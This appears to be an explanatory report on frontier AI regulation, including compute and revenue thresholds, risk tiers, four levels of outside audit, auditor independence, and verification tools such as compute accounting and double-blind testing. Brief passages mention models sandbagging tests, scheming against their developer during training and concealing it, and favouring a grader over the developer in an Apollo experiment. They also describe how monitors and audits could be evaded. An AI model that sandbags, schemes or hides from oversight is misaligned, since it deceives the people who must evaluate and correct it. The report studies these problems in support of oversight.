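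Three US states set the compute threshold ten times higher, covering developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315, a bill that the Illinois legislature sent to the governor in June 2026. It closely follows laws in California and New York. In all three states, the heaviest duties apply to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. In Illinois, these duties include outside audits.

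Developers can work out the compute figure before training begins. By a common rule of thumb, training a standard language model takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the learned numbers in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The model inside the triage assistant might have 200 billion parameters and be trained on 25 trillion tokens of text. Training it would then take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below the American one.

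Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in ability. Brundage and colleagues use pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. Pre-training is the first stage of training and formerly used most of the computing power. Reinforcement learning, a later stage, has since become more important, and so has the computing a finished model does while it works on an answer. No threshold for training compute can capture the latter.

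Revenue is an even weaker indicator of danger. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A company funded by investors could train a model capable of such harm before it had sold anything. The revenue threshold makes more sense as a measure of which companies can afford to comply. Brundage and colleagues worry that small start-ups unable to pay for even a light audit might give up on launching products.

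### By test results and by distance from the best

Developers have also set thresholds for themselves. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, recounts that many leading companies published risk frameworks after making commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The frameworks typically name a dangerous ability and the safeguards required for a model that has it. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework included a category for models that might copy and adapt themselves without human help.

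Testers check whether a model has crossed such a threshold by giving it tasks from the dangerous field. They may also compare how far people get with the model's help and with an ordinary internet search. If the model succeeds at the tasks, that is fairly good evidence that it is dangerous, but failure is weaker evidence that it is safe, because the testers may not have brought out everything it can do. Caputo and colleagues therefore treat test results as lower bounds on a model's abilities. They also warn that these abilities can be uneven, so tests in a few areas may miss a dangerous skill in another.

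Another way to sort models is by how far they trail the best. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier AI if it is within one year of the best, measured by scores on a wide range of general tests. They recommend AAL-2, one level above the minimum, as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. That group might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best at the time. The triage assistant's model is eight months behind, so it meets the one-year test. Its developer falls outside the narrower group, assuming none of its other systems from the past year came within three months of the best.

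This definition moves with the technology, so legislators don't have to keep raising a numerical threshold. But it measures a model's rank, and the harm a model can do depends on its absolute ability. A model that could help someone build a weapon last January still can this January, even if newer models have pushed it out of the frontier class. The definition also misses a system, such as one trained on biological data, that is dangerous in its field but poor at everything else. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate thresholds for such specialised risks. They also point out that few systems would be in scope if general scores stopped rising quickly, since the gap between last year's best score and today's would be small. If the slowdown lasted, competitors would probably catch up and fill the class again.

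### Tiers from expected harm

Use, compute, revenue and test scores all stand in for harm. Caputo and colleagues would rather estimate the harm itself where possible, as nuclear and aviation engineers do:

expected harm = likelihood × severity.

In their example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable but a 5% chance unacceptable. For fairly insignificant harm, an 85% chance might be acceptable but a 95% chance unacceptable. They want governments and the public to set these thresholds, although in practice the companies have mostly set them.

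Whoever sets the boundaries between tiers also decides in advance which precautions each tier requires. Deciding in advance matters because a company that has just paid for a large training run has a strong incentive to judge the model acceptable. One way to set the precautions is a risk budget, in which the developer estimates how much each precaution costs and how much it helps, then chooses any mix that brings the model down to an acceptable tier. For example, using the memo's arbitrary figures, a new way of making the model refuse dangerous requests might make dangerous answers 10% harder to obtain for $500,000. Alternatively, a regulator can prescribe the precautions regardless of cost, which may be better while the science is immature and regulators don't trust companies to weigh cost against risk. If no precautions are enough, the developer should not release the model.

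Some precautions have to start before anyone can test the model. Thieves could steal its weights during training, for instance, so the developer needs a provisional tier, based on a forecast, before training starts. Caputo and colleagues propose that the developer check the tier during training, after training, and again if the model or the threats change after release.

The weak input is the likelihood. It is manageable for accidents that people can count. If 2,000 patients a year arrive at the hospital needing treatment at once, and the assistant wrongly tells one in fifty of them to wait, that makes 40 patients a year. Deliberate misuse is much harder to estimate. Suppose that ten groups a year try to use a model for a serious attack, that each has a one-in-ten chance of getting past the safeguards, and that one in a hundred of those who do so succeeds because of the model. The chance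 of such an attack is then about 1% a year:

10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01.

If all three guesses are too low by a factor of 1.7, the chance is about 5%, and the model goes from acceptable to unacceptable in the memo's example. Probably no one can know the number of such groups that precisely. Developers have little information about them, and Caputo and colleagues think governments are better placed to study them. The likelihood can also change suddenly if someone publishes a new way around the safeguards.

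Severity can also be uncertain, especially for a model that escapes its developer's control. But although legislators can't determine how many people will attempt an attack, they can at least choose a level of severity to guard against, as the US states did with 50 deaths or serious injuries.

According to the memo, the prospects for estimating expected harm are best for cyberattacks, because organisations already report incidents and small attacks on weak systems will probably come before large ones on strong systems. To allow for errors in estimates for other risks, it recommends safety margins that grow with the uncertainty and with the tier. Where nobody can produce a usable number, it recommends that developers describe representative scenarios and set tiers by how much of each scenario has come true. If that also fails, they should return to capability thresholds, so tiers for the gravest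 risks may often depend on capability rather than expected harm.

### One model under every rule

| Rule | Fact it uses | Result for the triage assistant or its model |
|---|---|---|
| EU classes | Sorts emergency patients | High risk |
| EU compute threshold | 3 × 10²⁵ operations, above 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk |
| US state compute threshold | 3 × 10²⁵ operations, below 10²⁶ | Not covered |
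| US state revenue threshold | $200 million, below $500 million | Not a large developer |
| Developer's own threshold | No real help with a biological weapon | No extra safeguards |
| One-year definition | Eight months behind | Frontier AI |
| Three-month definition | Eight months behind | Outside the most advanced group |
| Expected harm | 40 urgent patients a year told to wait; misuse unknown | High for accidents, unclear for misuse |

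Some of these disagreements are harmless because the classifications address different risks. The EU's high-risk class, for example, is meant to protect patients from bad triage decisions, not to assess whether the same model could help a terrorist.

The compute thresholds, the developer's tests and the distance from the best model are all meant to pick out models with new and possibly dangerous abilities. When they give different results for a model, at least one is probably wrong. Here the EU presumes a systemic risk that the developer's tests did not find, so either the EU's threshold is too low for this model or the tests missed the risk.

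### Whether to count compute or test capability

The practical case for using compute is that a developer knows how much it will use before it spends the money, and doesn't have to rely on anyone's judgement about what a model can do. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by capability, but concede that proxies like compute are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

Google set out the opposing case in October 2023, while EU negotiators were still settling the Act. Its paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, accepts that larger models tend to be more capable, but only if the design, training method and data stay the same, and in practice these keep changing. The paper's examples are Mistral 7B, a small model that did surprisingly well for its size, and models that learn from the outputs of larger ones.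 It compares capability tests to crash tests, which show how a car performs without a factory inspection.

The objection about changing methods has held up well, and a fixed compute threshold could go out of date quickly. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A model that initially took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, which is above only the EU's threshold. After another year it would take 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds.

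A compute threshold determines which developers have to produce evidence of safety, so it can be useful without showing which models are safer. Google's paper is therefore less convincing where it compares two models trained with equal compute, one carefully tested and the other not. It correctly concludes that compute cannot show which is safer, but the careless developer would also have to produce the evidence. Capability tests that take a model's safeguards into account, which the paper considers an advantage, will put the model in too low a tier if attackers can remove those safeguards.

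Google also had an interest in the outcome. It wanted voluntary codes to define the tests, and said it would be disproportionate to require outside testing of all such models. Under that arrangement, a developer could largely determine its own tier. The paper acknowledged that the tests were immature and that capability is not the same as risk, since a weaker model can do more harm in a more sensitive use.

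Capability tests are hard to time well, whoever runs them. Testers can examine early versions of a model during training, but these don't reliably show what the finished model will do, and by the time the finished model can be tested, its weights are already worth stealing. After release, users may draw out abilities the testers never saw by giving the model new tools or more computing time.

The EU's presumption is a reasonable compromise because it uses compute to decide whom to examine first and allows the result to be corrected. The US state thresholds are simpler but don't distinguish a capable model from an expensive one. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting expert regulators grant quick exemptions, and they insist that any threshold written into law must be easy to change. Exemptions help a developer whose model is less dangerous than its compute suggests, but they don't address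 a small specialised model that is more dangerous than it looks. Its developer would have no reason to apply for an exemption and might never have to run the test that would reveal the danger, because the model falls below every threshold.

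## What an auditor does at each of the four AI Assurance Levels

When a developer's tier calls for an outside audit, someone still has to decide how deep the audit goes. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the auditor mostly trusts what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor trusts that the samples they examined resemble the rest. At AAL-3, the auditor trusts that the monitoring works, and at AAL-4 the auditor checks the monitoring too.

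| Level | Length | Access to the models | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box: the model's outputs | One organisation or a small team |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box: some of the internals | One or more accredited organisations |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box: everything, including the weights | Several accredited auditors under a lead auditor |
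| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | White-box, plus the chips and data centres | Independently chosen teams, probably with governments involved |

To see what changes from one level to the next, suppose the triage assistant's developer claims, "None of our models gives real help with a cyberattack, and we test every model for this before anyone uses it."

### AAL-1: trusting the company's statements

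The auditor examines one system, usually the one on sale. They send requests to several versions of the model and can switch off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. They can read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and the scores it uses to pick each next word. They run their own private tests for dangerous abilities and do some red-teaming, attacking the system as a hostile user would. The company supplies an organisation chart, an overview of its safeguards and written statements about how it trained the model. The auditor also interviews a few key people about who reports to whom.

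After three weeks of this, the auditor might report finding no evidence that the model inside the triage assistant can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They would probably have noticed an ability that shows up in standard tests, a safeguard that plainly fails, or a policy that contradicts the company's own documents. They could easily have missed an ability that appears only with skilled and patient prompting. The auditor has seen only one system, so the second half of the claim, that the developer tests every model, rests almost entirely on the developer's word.

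Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, among the first AAL-1 audits. The review covered Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR studied the company's method, test results, deployment information and descriptions of safeguards. METR has also read an unredacted safety document to tell the public whether the company's redactions were reasonable. When it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex-Max, METR projected how capable OpenAI's later models might become, partly from information OpenAI had given it privately, so anyone who relies on that projection is trusting OpenAI as well as METR. Three of the proposal's authors work at METR, so the classification isn't independent, although it puts METR's work at the lowest level.

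### AAL-2: trusting the samples

An auditor at AAL-2 uses the company's documents as a guide but relies mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests to see whether staff ran them as described. They remove all of a model's safeguards and study how it behaves. They also check for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They compare a statistical fingerprint of the model they tested with that of the model customers use. The company gives them samples of the training logs, part of the training data, and records of past incidents and of how it divided up its computing power. They interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams to help determine whether people follow the written procedures.

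The auditor could now report that they had reproduced the developer's cyberattack tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure for the triage assistant's model. This audit would probably expose a developer that published only its favourable results or had a written release procedure that staff didn't follow. But the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the parts they didn't examine resemble the parts they did.

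The second assumption is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the developer put 40 models and major updates into use last year, and skipped the cyberattack tests for two of them. If the auditor checks eight of the 40, chosen at random, the chance of missing both is

(32 × 31) ÷ (40 × 39) ≈ 0.64.

Even if the auditor checks 20, the chance is about 24%. And if the developer leaves the two off the list the auditor samples from, the auditor will never find them.

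### AAL-3: trusting the monitoring

At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for several years, brings in specialists, and may examine any system, process or decision in the company. The auditors have the weights of every model and can follow internal messages about safety and security. They review important decisions, such as starting a training run or granting an exception to a safety rule, while the company is making them. Automated monitors track how the models behave, where the company deploys them and how it uses its computing power.

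The auditors no longer have to rely on the developer's list of models, because they can do compute accounting: they compare the computing power the company has with the work it has declared. Suppose the triage assistant's developer runs 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In a year of about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, they can perform

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations.

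If the logs account for 90% of this, the remaining tenth is 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is enough to train a model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Compute accounting can therefore rule out only hidden training runs larger than the unexplained remainder. Brundage and colleagues include a similar limit in their example conclusion for this level, which is that there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed size.

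The auditors still assume that the monitoring works as intended and that at least one of them is honest and competent. A company that tampered with the monitors, or bought chips altered before delivery, might deceive them. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high.

This level also needs an oversight body that receives the full reports and can inspect the audit itself, and someone other than the company has to pay the auditors.

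### AAL-4: checking the monitoring

The auditors now assume that the company may be trying to cheat and has plenty of money and skill to do so. They require logs that reveal any tampering, and hardware attestation, in which a chip gives cryptographic proof of what it is running. They take sample chips apart to look for alterations. Several audit teams, selected independently and with no shared dependencies, make unannounced visits to data centres. Employees can earn a bounty for reporting undeclared computing power, and other specialists attack the verification system to test it.

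With all this in place, the auditors should be able to detect even fairly small hidden training runs, or a copy of a model that the company is secretly running without safeguards. The idea comes from how arms control treaties are verified. Brundage and colleagues suggest it could be used, for example, to check an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

They name two things that could still defeat an AAL-4 audit: a completely new method of evasion, and an unknown weakness in a well-studied cryptographic algorithm. That list is probably too short, because the EUCLEAK flaw was in software that implemented a sound algorithm, and hardware attestation would depend on similar chips and software.

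Brundage and colleagues considered neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 feasible when they wrote, and they call all four descriptions "preliminary sketches" that still need a more rigorous specification. Some details are inconsistent. For example, they describe AAL-1 access as black-box, but it includes the chain of thought and the word scores, which count as gray-box under their own definitions. They also reserve AAL-2 for accredited auditors, but elsewhere recommend that somebody set up the accreditation programme.

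### Why the higher levels cover the whole company

An auditor who assesses the triage assistant correctly can still misjudge the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways to make this kind of abstraction error.

The simplest approach is to audit the best-behaved product. A developer usually has many models, including unfinished versions, research models that only its staff use, and versions for particular customers, some with fewer safeguards. The triage assistant might be well controlled while the developer's engineers work with a far more capable model that can change the company's code.

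An auditor may also test a configuration that nobody uses. The same weights can behave quite differently after someone edits the system prompt, connects a new tool or relaxes a filter.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model may refuse to plan a cyberattack when a user asks for one in a chat, but carry one out when another program splits the work into innocent-looking steps. Conversely, a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls. In both cases, an auditor who tested only the model would misjudge the system's risk.

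The last error concerns security. The hospital's connection to the assistant may be well protected while the model's weights are stored on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor had approved. At least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

To avoid such errors, the lead auditor has to study models, computing hardware and governance together, because each can expose gaps in what the auditor knows about the others. Suppose the compute records show a large block of work in March that belongs to no declared model. Staff describe it as a failed experiment, but the minutes of an April meeting show that managers approved the resulting model for use inside the company. An auditor would not have learned of this model by testing only the triage assistant, and might not have realised how large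 it was from the minutes alone.

A wider scope has a drawback, though, because "The company manages its risks well" is as hard to test as "The assistant is safe". The auditor still has to break it down into specific claims and then combine the findings. Brundage and colleagues give no rule for combining them, but they call for research into an organisational safety case, a structured argument about the whole company.

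### Combining many findings into one grade

The four-grade scheme for whole AI systems by Kim and colleagues does have such a rule. They divide a system's life into five stages: planning, data, modelling, testing, and deployment. Across these stages there are 41 topics, and the assessors rate each topic twice, once for how people worked and once for what came of it. Each of the 82 ratings is lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The worst rating in a stage determines its grade:

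| Worst result in the stage | Grade |
|---|---|
| Something the assessors could not rate for lack of access | 1 |
| Lagging | 2 |
| Basic | 3 |
| Intermediate or industry-leading | 4 |

The grade for the whole system is then the lowest grade of any stage.

Suppose the triage assistant gets 81 industry-leading ratings and one lagging one, because nobody has considered what to do if it starts to harm patients, including how to switch it off. Deployment gets a 2 and the other four stages get a 4, so the assistant gets a 2 overall, which is below the baseline the industry expects. Averaging the ratings on a scale of 1 to 4 would give it 3.96, an almost perfect score. The lowest-grade rule is better here because excellent documentation of the data doesn't protect patients from the harm.

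But the rule treats every fault alike. The assistant would also get a 2 if its one lagging rating were for failing to document the data stage, and so would a system with 40 lagging ratings. A developer with two serious faults gets no credit for fixing one of them.

The rule also magnifies the assessors' mistakes. Suppose they wrongly rate a topic as lagging 2% of the time, independently for each rating. The chance that a flawless system gets at least one such rating, and therefore a 2, is

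1 − 0.98⁸² ≈ 0.81.

Some of the experts Kim and colleagues interviewed worried that assessors would judge inconsistently. Lack of access is a bigger problem. In their two trials, the researchers collected no data, performance figures or documentation from the systems, so on the plainest reading of their own rule, both systems would have received a 1.

A developer might even prefer a result of "inadequate access". If it knows that one topic would be rated as lagging, it can withhold the evidence to avoid a failing grade. Brundage and colleagues borrow a remedy from accounting and say that the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

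An auditor who makes an overall judgement can treat the missing off switch as disqualifying and the missing document as minor. They can also notice that two acceptable parts are dangerous together, which the lowest-grade rule can't detect because it considers each rating separately. But another auditor may find the judgement hard to reproduce, and the client can dispute it. Publishing the stage grades beside the overall grade, as Kim and colleagues do in their report template, restores some of the information lost in a single grade.

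The same problem will arise with the AALs when an auditor has looked more deeply at some parts of a company than at others. Suppose the auditor studied the models as thoroughly as AAL-3 requires but took the developer's word about its hardware. For the claim that the developer tests every model, the auditor should report the lowest level, because an undeclared model could be running on the unchecked hardware. For a claim about the triage assistant alone, the gap matters much less. Giving each claim its own level would therefore be more informative than giving the company a single level.

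### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Deep access achieves little if the auditor has a reason to keep quiet about what they find. Outside testing is mostly voluntary for frontier developers, and they have a large say in its timing, scope and publication. An evaluator who embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next model.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting plants had to send the regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor they chose and paid themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For two years, these plants were randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians measured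 the pollution again at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on the accuracy of their readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in the smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors had often reported readings just below the limit. Under the new rules, they were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

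This is strong evidence that auditors can mislead the regulator on a large scale when the client chooses and pays them, and that different incentives can largely correct this. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

The package would also be harder to apply to AI. A technician can remeasure a chimney in a short visit and compare the result with a fixed limit. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and much of it is judgement. The nearest equivalent to remeasuring is Brundage and colleagues' suggestion that a second auditor with the same access could redo some audits, but this would be expensive. Random assignment needs a large pool of competent auditors, and they estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Random assignment might also send a specialist in biological weapons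 to examine a company's network security.

Accountants have had the same problem with being paid by the companies they audit. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Arthur Andersen therefore stood to lose a lot of income if it upset Enron, and it was partly checking work it had helped design. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping audits separate from consulting, requiring a waiting period before people move between a developer and its auditor, and making both sides disclose their financial ties.

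Some of these rules are hard to apply in such a small industry. Other professions often cap fees from a single client at 10% or 15% of a firm's income. A firm that audited only frontier developers, for equal fees, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and there may not be that many developers. Brundage and colleagues think that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also take on other work. Many of the best-qualified people also own shares in a developer they used to work for, and can't easily sell them if the company is private. The proposal would bar them from leading an audit of that developer but let them help as specialists if they disclose the shares.

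### Proposals for making auditors independent

An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still hope for another contract. Brundage and colleagues therefore want research into other sources of money, such as insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers or a levy on the industry. They see promise in insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer has less reason to care about harms that its policy excludes, and these may include the largest ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular funding model, but they say the field should make progress on this by the end of 2026.

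The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect a fee from AI companies, and assign an auditor to each audit. The common fund and neutral assignment match two parts of the Gujarat design, and they would remove an auditor's main reason to please a developer. The weakness is that the fee would be voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could stay out unless customers or the law pressured it to join.

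Someone also has to check the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit overseer modelled on the board that the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. It would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors for serious violations and withdraw their accreditation. The government would approve its standards, but the overseer could pay more than government salaries and so compete with AI companies for staff. Auditors would first need a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then add specialities such as biosecurity. Experience with financial auditors suggests that an overseer helps but doesn't prevent all poor work. The board's inspectors have repeatedly found auditors ticking boxes and paying too little attention to detail.

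Desai (2026), the CEO of Schellman, also raises the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" in an opinion piece about a recent agreement on AI at the White House. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

An overseer independent of the companies may still depend on politicians. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. Partly for that reason, it wants private auditors to do the work under federal supervision. But the clearinghouse would face the same pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. To make it harder for one government to capture the overseer, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting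 several governments appoint and remove its board members. They would also fill many of the seats with people from outside the AI and auditing industries.

### Published terms and early pilots

Until such bodies exist, readers can at least ask to see the terms under which an evaluator worked. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has issued its first standard, AEF-1. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Their pay may not depend on the result, and they must be free to choose their own methods. Brundage, whose colleagues at AVERI helped write the standard, calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed one for full audits.

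AVERI is planning pilot audits with companies but doesn't intend to become a regular auditor. It has published a list of its backers, which includes an insurer of AI systems and several current and former employees of frontier developers. No single donor provides most of its money. Five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have offered it free use of their models. A reader of an audit report would want to know about ties like these, although they don't show bias.

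Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute ran a pilot to address a different obstacle. A developer doesn't want to hand over its model, and an auditor doesn't want to show the test questions to the developer, who could train the model to answer them. The partners used software called PySyft and a sealed-off area inside Nvidia chips to run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. So far this has worked only on small models that no customer uses.

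Independence also can't make up for a badly chosen question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. To avoid these failures, whoever commissions an audit has to start by asking whom the system could harm and how. For the triage assistant, that means asking how often it tells urgent patients to wait, even if the developer would rather have an auditor confirm that it is no use to hackers.

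## How the dates and costs projected for the higher levels were reached

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues projected a date and a rough cost for each level. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on significant investment beginning soon.

| Level | When such an audit becomes feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Already feasible | About $300,000 to $600,000 per audit |
| AAL-2 | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more per audit |
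| AAL-3 | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The AAL-2 date had conditions too: someone had to pay for better ways to protect developers' secrets, and auditors had to standardise their methods.

### Where the figures came from

Brundage and colleagues published no derivation for the dates or the costs. They "loosely estimate" the costs "with very high uncertainty", and give no team size, daily rate or computing budget. They explain at length why the higher levels are hard, but not how long each difficulty should take to overcome. In his launch post, Brundage describes the paper as only a vision, with detailed standards still to come, and doesn't explain the dates either.

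The figures are therefore most likely expert judgement. Some of the authors evaluate frontier models professionally, and they say in an appendix on current practice that they relied on their own experience where they had no published source. Their judgement is most trustworthy for AAL-1, because evaluators had already run pilots and could know how much work one took, whereas nobody had experience of an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit.

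The projected dates and costs don't seem to come from analogy with other industries. The paper's appendix on food safety, aviation, financial auditing and other fields draws lessons about how to organise audits, not about prices or timetables. The history in that appendix would suggest later dates, since product-testing organisations took decades to develop their standards. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) did use analogy openly, studying auditing regimes in nine industries to work out who should audit which parts of advanced AI and how much capacity public bodies might need. Readers can see where such an estimate comes from and dispute the comparison, since AI may differ from those industries.

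### What the prices probably leave out

The budget of Brundage's own institute, AVERI, allows a rough check. According to The Decoder, AVERI was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff. If that money is for two years, each person costs about $460,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the price of an AAL-1 audit would pay for four people for two to four months, and $1 million would pay for five people for about five months. Both fit the descriptions of the levels. At AAL-3, $5 million a year would pay for 11 people, which seems too few for a team that is allowed to examine anything in a large company and follows important decisions as managers make them.

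The price projected for AAL-4, "several million dollars a year", looks too low if it includes equipment. In June 2026 Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft design for monitoring data centres under an agreement between rival states. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept such a system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. If the triage assistant's developer paid $30,000 for each of its 10,000 chips, or $300 million in all, the 1% limit would be $3 million and the 10% limit $30 million. For a developer with 50 times as many chips, the limits would be $150 million and $1.5 billion. These are limits on what people would pay, not estimates of the actual cost, but they suggest that the projected price covers little more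 than the auditors' fees.

Brundage and colleagues also project the same cost for AAL-3 and AAL-4, although AAL-4 adds more audit teams, unannounced visits and chip dismantling. They expect automation to make audits cheaper, but think auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing power for tests.

### Proving that nothing was left out

The dates for the two highest levels depend on solving three technical problems. The hardest is completeness, which means an auditor has to know that the company has not withheld anything that would change the conclusion. Very small actions can matter, such as switching off a safety feature or carrying a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick.

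Large hidden projects are easier to detect because they need a lot of computing power. In a brief on verifying frontier AI, the UN (2025) listed the amount of computing power, and how it is split between training and use, among the things inspectors could check then or in the near future. But the total depends on what the rules count. For example, if a developer trains a small model on text written by a large one, someone must decide whether the large model's computing power counts toward the small model's total. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn that ambiguous accounting could create loopholes, and propose seven principles for closing them.

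Cankaya argues that even correct totals reveal too little, because they don't show which model ran or what it did. In the draft design, devices on the data centre's cables record the traffic between servers. They send the inspectors only a hash of each record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The company keeps the records. Later the inspectors choose some at random, and the company must enter them into a sealed-off computer system, which repeats the work, checks that it matches the records and discloses only what both sides agreed to.

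Random checks are good at catching large projects. If inspectors check a share *s* of all jobs, and a forbidden project consists of *k* jobs, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

If one job in a thousand is checked, a project of 5,000 jobs has a 99.3% chance of being caught, and a single job has a 0.1% chance. The calculation assumes that the devices cover every job, so it doesn't apply to a data centre the inspectors don't know about.

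The design is still a proposal, which Cankaya published partly so that specialists could find its mistakes. It relies on guards, cameras and inspections, because Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon make hardware fully tamper-proof against a highly capable opponent. It also needs a procedure for false alarms, because when a record doesn't match its hash, the cause may be a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory rather than cheating.

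A company can also leave out what happened during training, even if it hides no models. The evaluation group Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine training runs, because a model might start scheming against its developer partway through training and learn to conceal it before anyone tests the finished version. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo gave extra training to several intermediate versions of an OpenAI model. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version put its grader's preferences ahead of its developer's 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. The experiment shows that behaviour can change a lot during training, but it doesn't show that tests of the finished model would miss the change.

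Even a cooperative developer may not be able to give a complete account. Anthropic checks its training tasks for faults that could teach its models bad behaviour, but it has acknowledged that these checks did not catch some faulty tasks until after Claude Mythos Preview had trained on them.

### Checking secrets without exposing them

The clearest progress in 2026 was in technology for checking confidential material without revealing it. The 2024 PySyft trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had used only public material: GPT-2, a 2019 model, and a few questions from a published biology dataset, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In August 2026, Google DeepMind, AVERI and others used the same software to test a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on unpublished safety questions. *Piloting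 the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that AVERI couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the questions.

The test ran in Google's cloud on a machine that keeps data encrypted in memory. Both sides first approved the program the machine would run, and the hardware then produced cryptographic proof that it was running that program. The encrypted weights and questions were loaded only after this. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, and gave Google a confidential report.

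Parts of the program were trade secrets, so the partners let the owner hide a part only if it could call nothing except functions on an approved list, none of which could reach the network. AVERI could then approve code it couldn't read, knowing that the code couldn't send the questions out. Rebuilding all of Google's code in this form was too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted some of it without these checks.

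Google's own services also signed and verified the proof of what the machine was running. That is acceptable at AAL-2, but auditors at AAL-4 would need proof that doesn't depend on the company. The pilot used only one chip, whereas the largest models run on many. The partners next aim to make the method work across several connected machines.

The pilot's partners put the extra computing at under 5%, citing Nvidia's measurements, and found that the main burden was the human work of agreeing contracts and reviewing code. The pilot doesn't show what an auditor would charge, because AVERI took no payment.

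Brundage and colleagues also hope to use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing anything else. For example, a developer might prove that the model it serves to customers is the one that passed the audit. In January they wrote that such proofs needed to become much more efficient to be practical at scale. In June, Cankaya still treated them as an alternative for "if and when they mature".

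### Monitoring continuously

At the higher levels, auditors also have to notice when a change makes their earlier findings outdated. The most promising part of this problem is proving which version of a model is running. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from a meeting on AI verification, this appears feasible with current methods and would show users whether they are getting the model the auditors tested.

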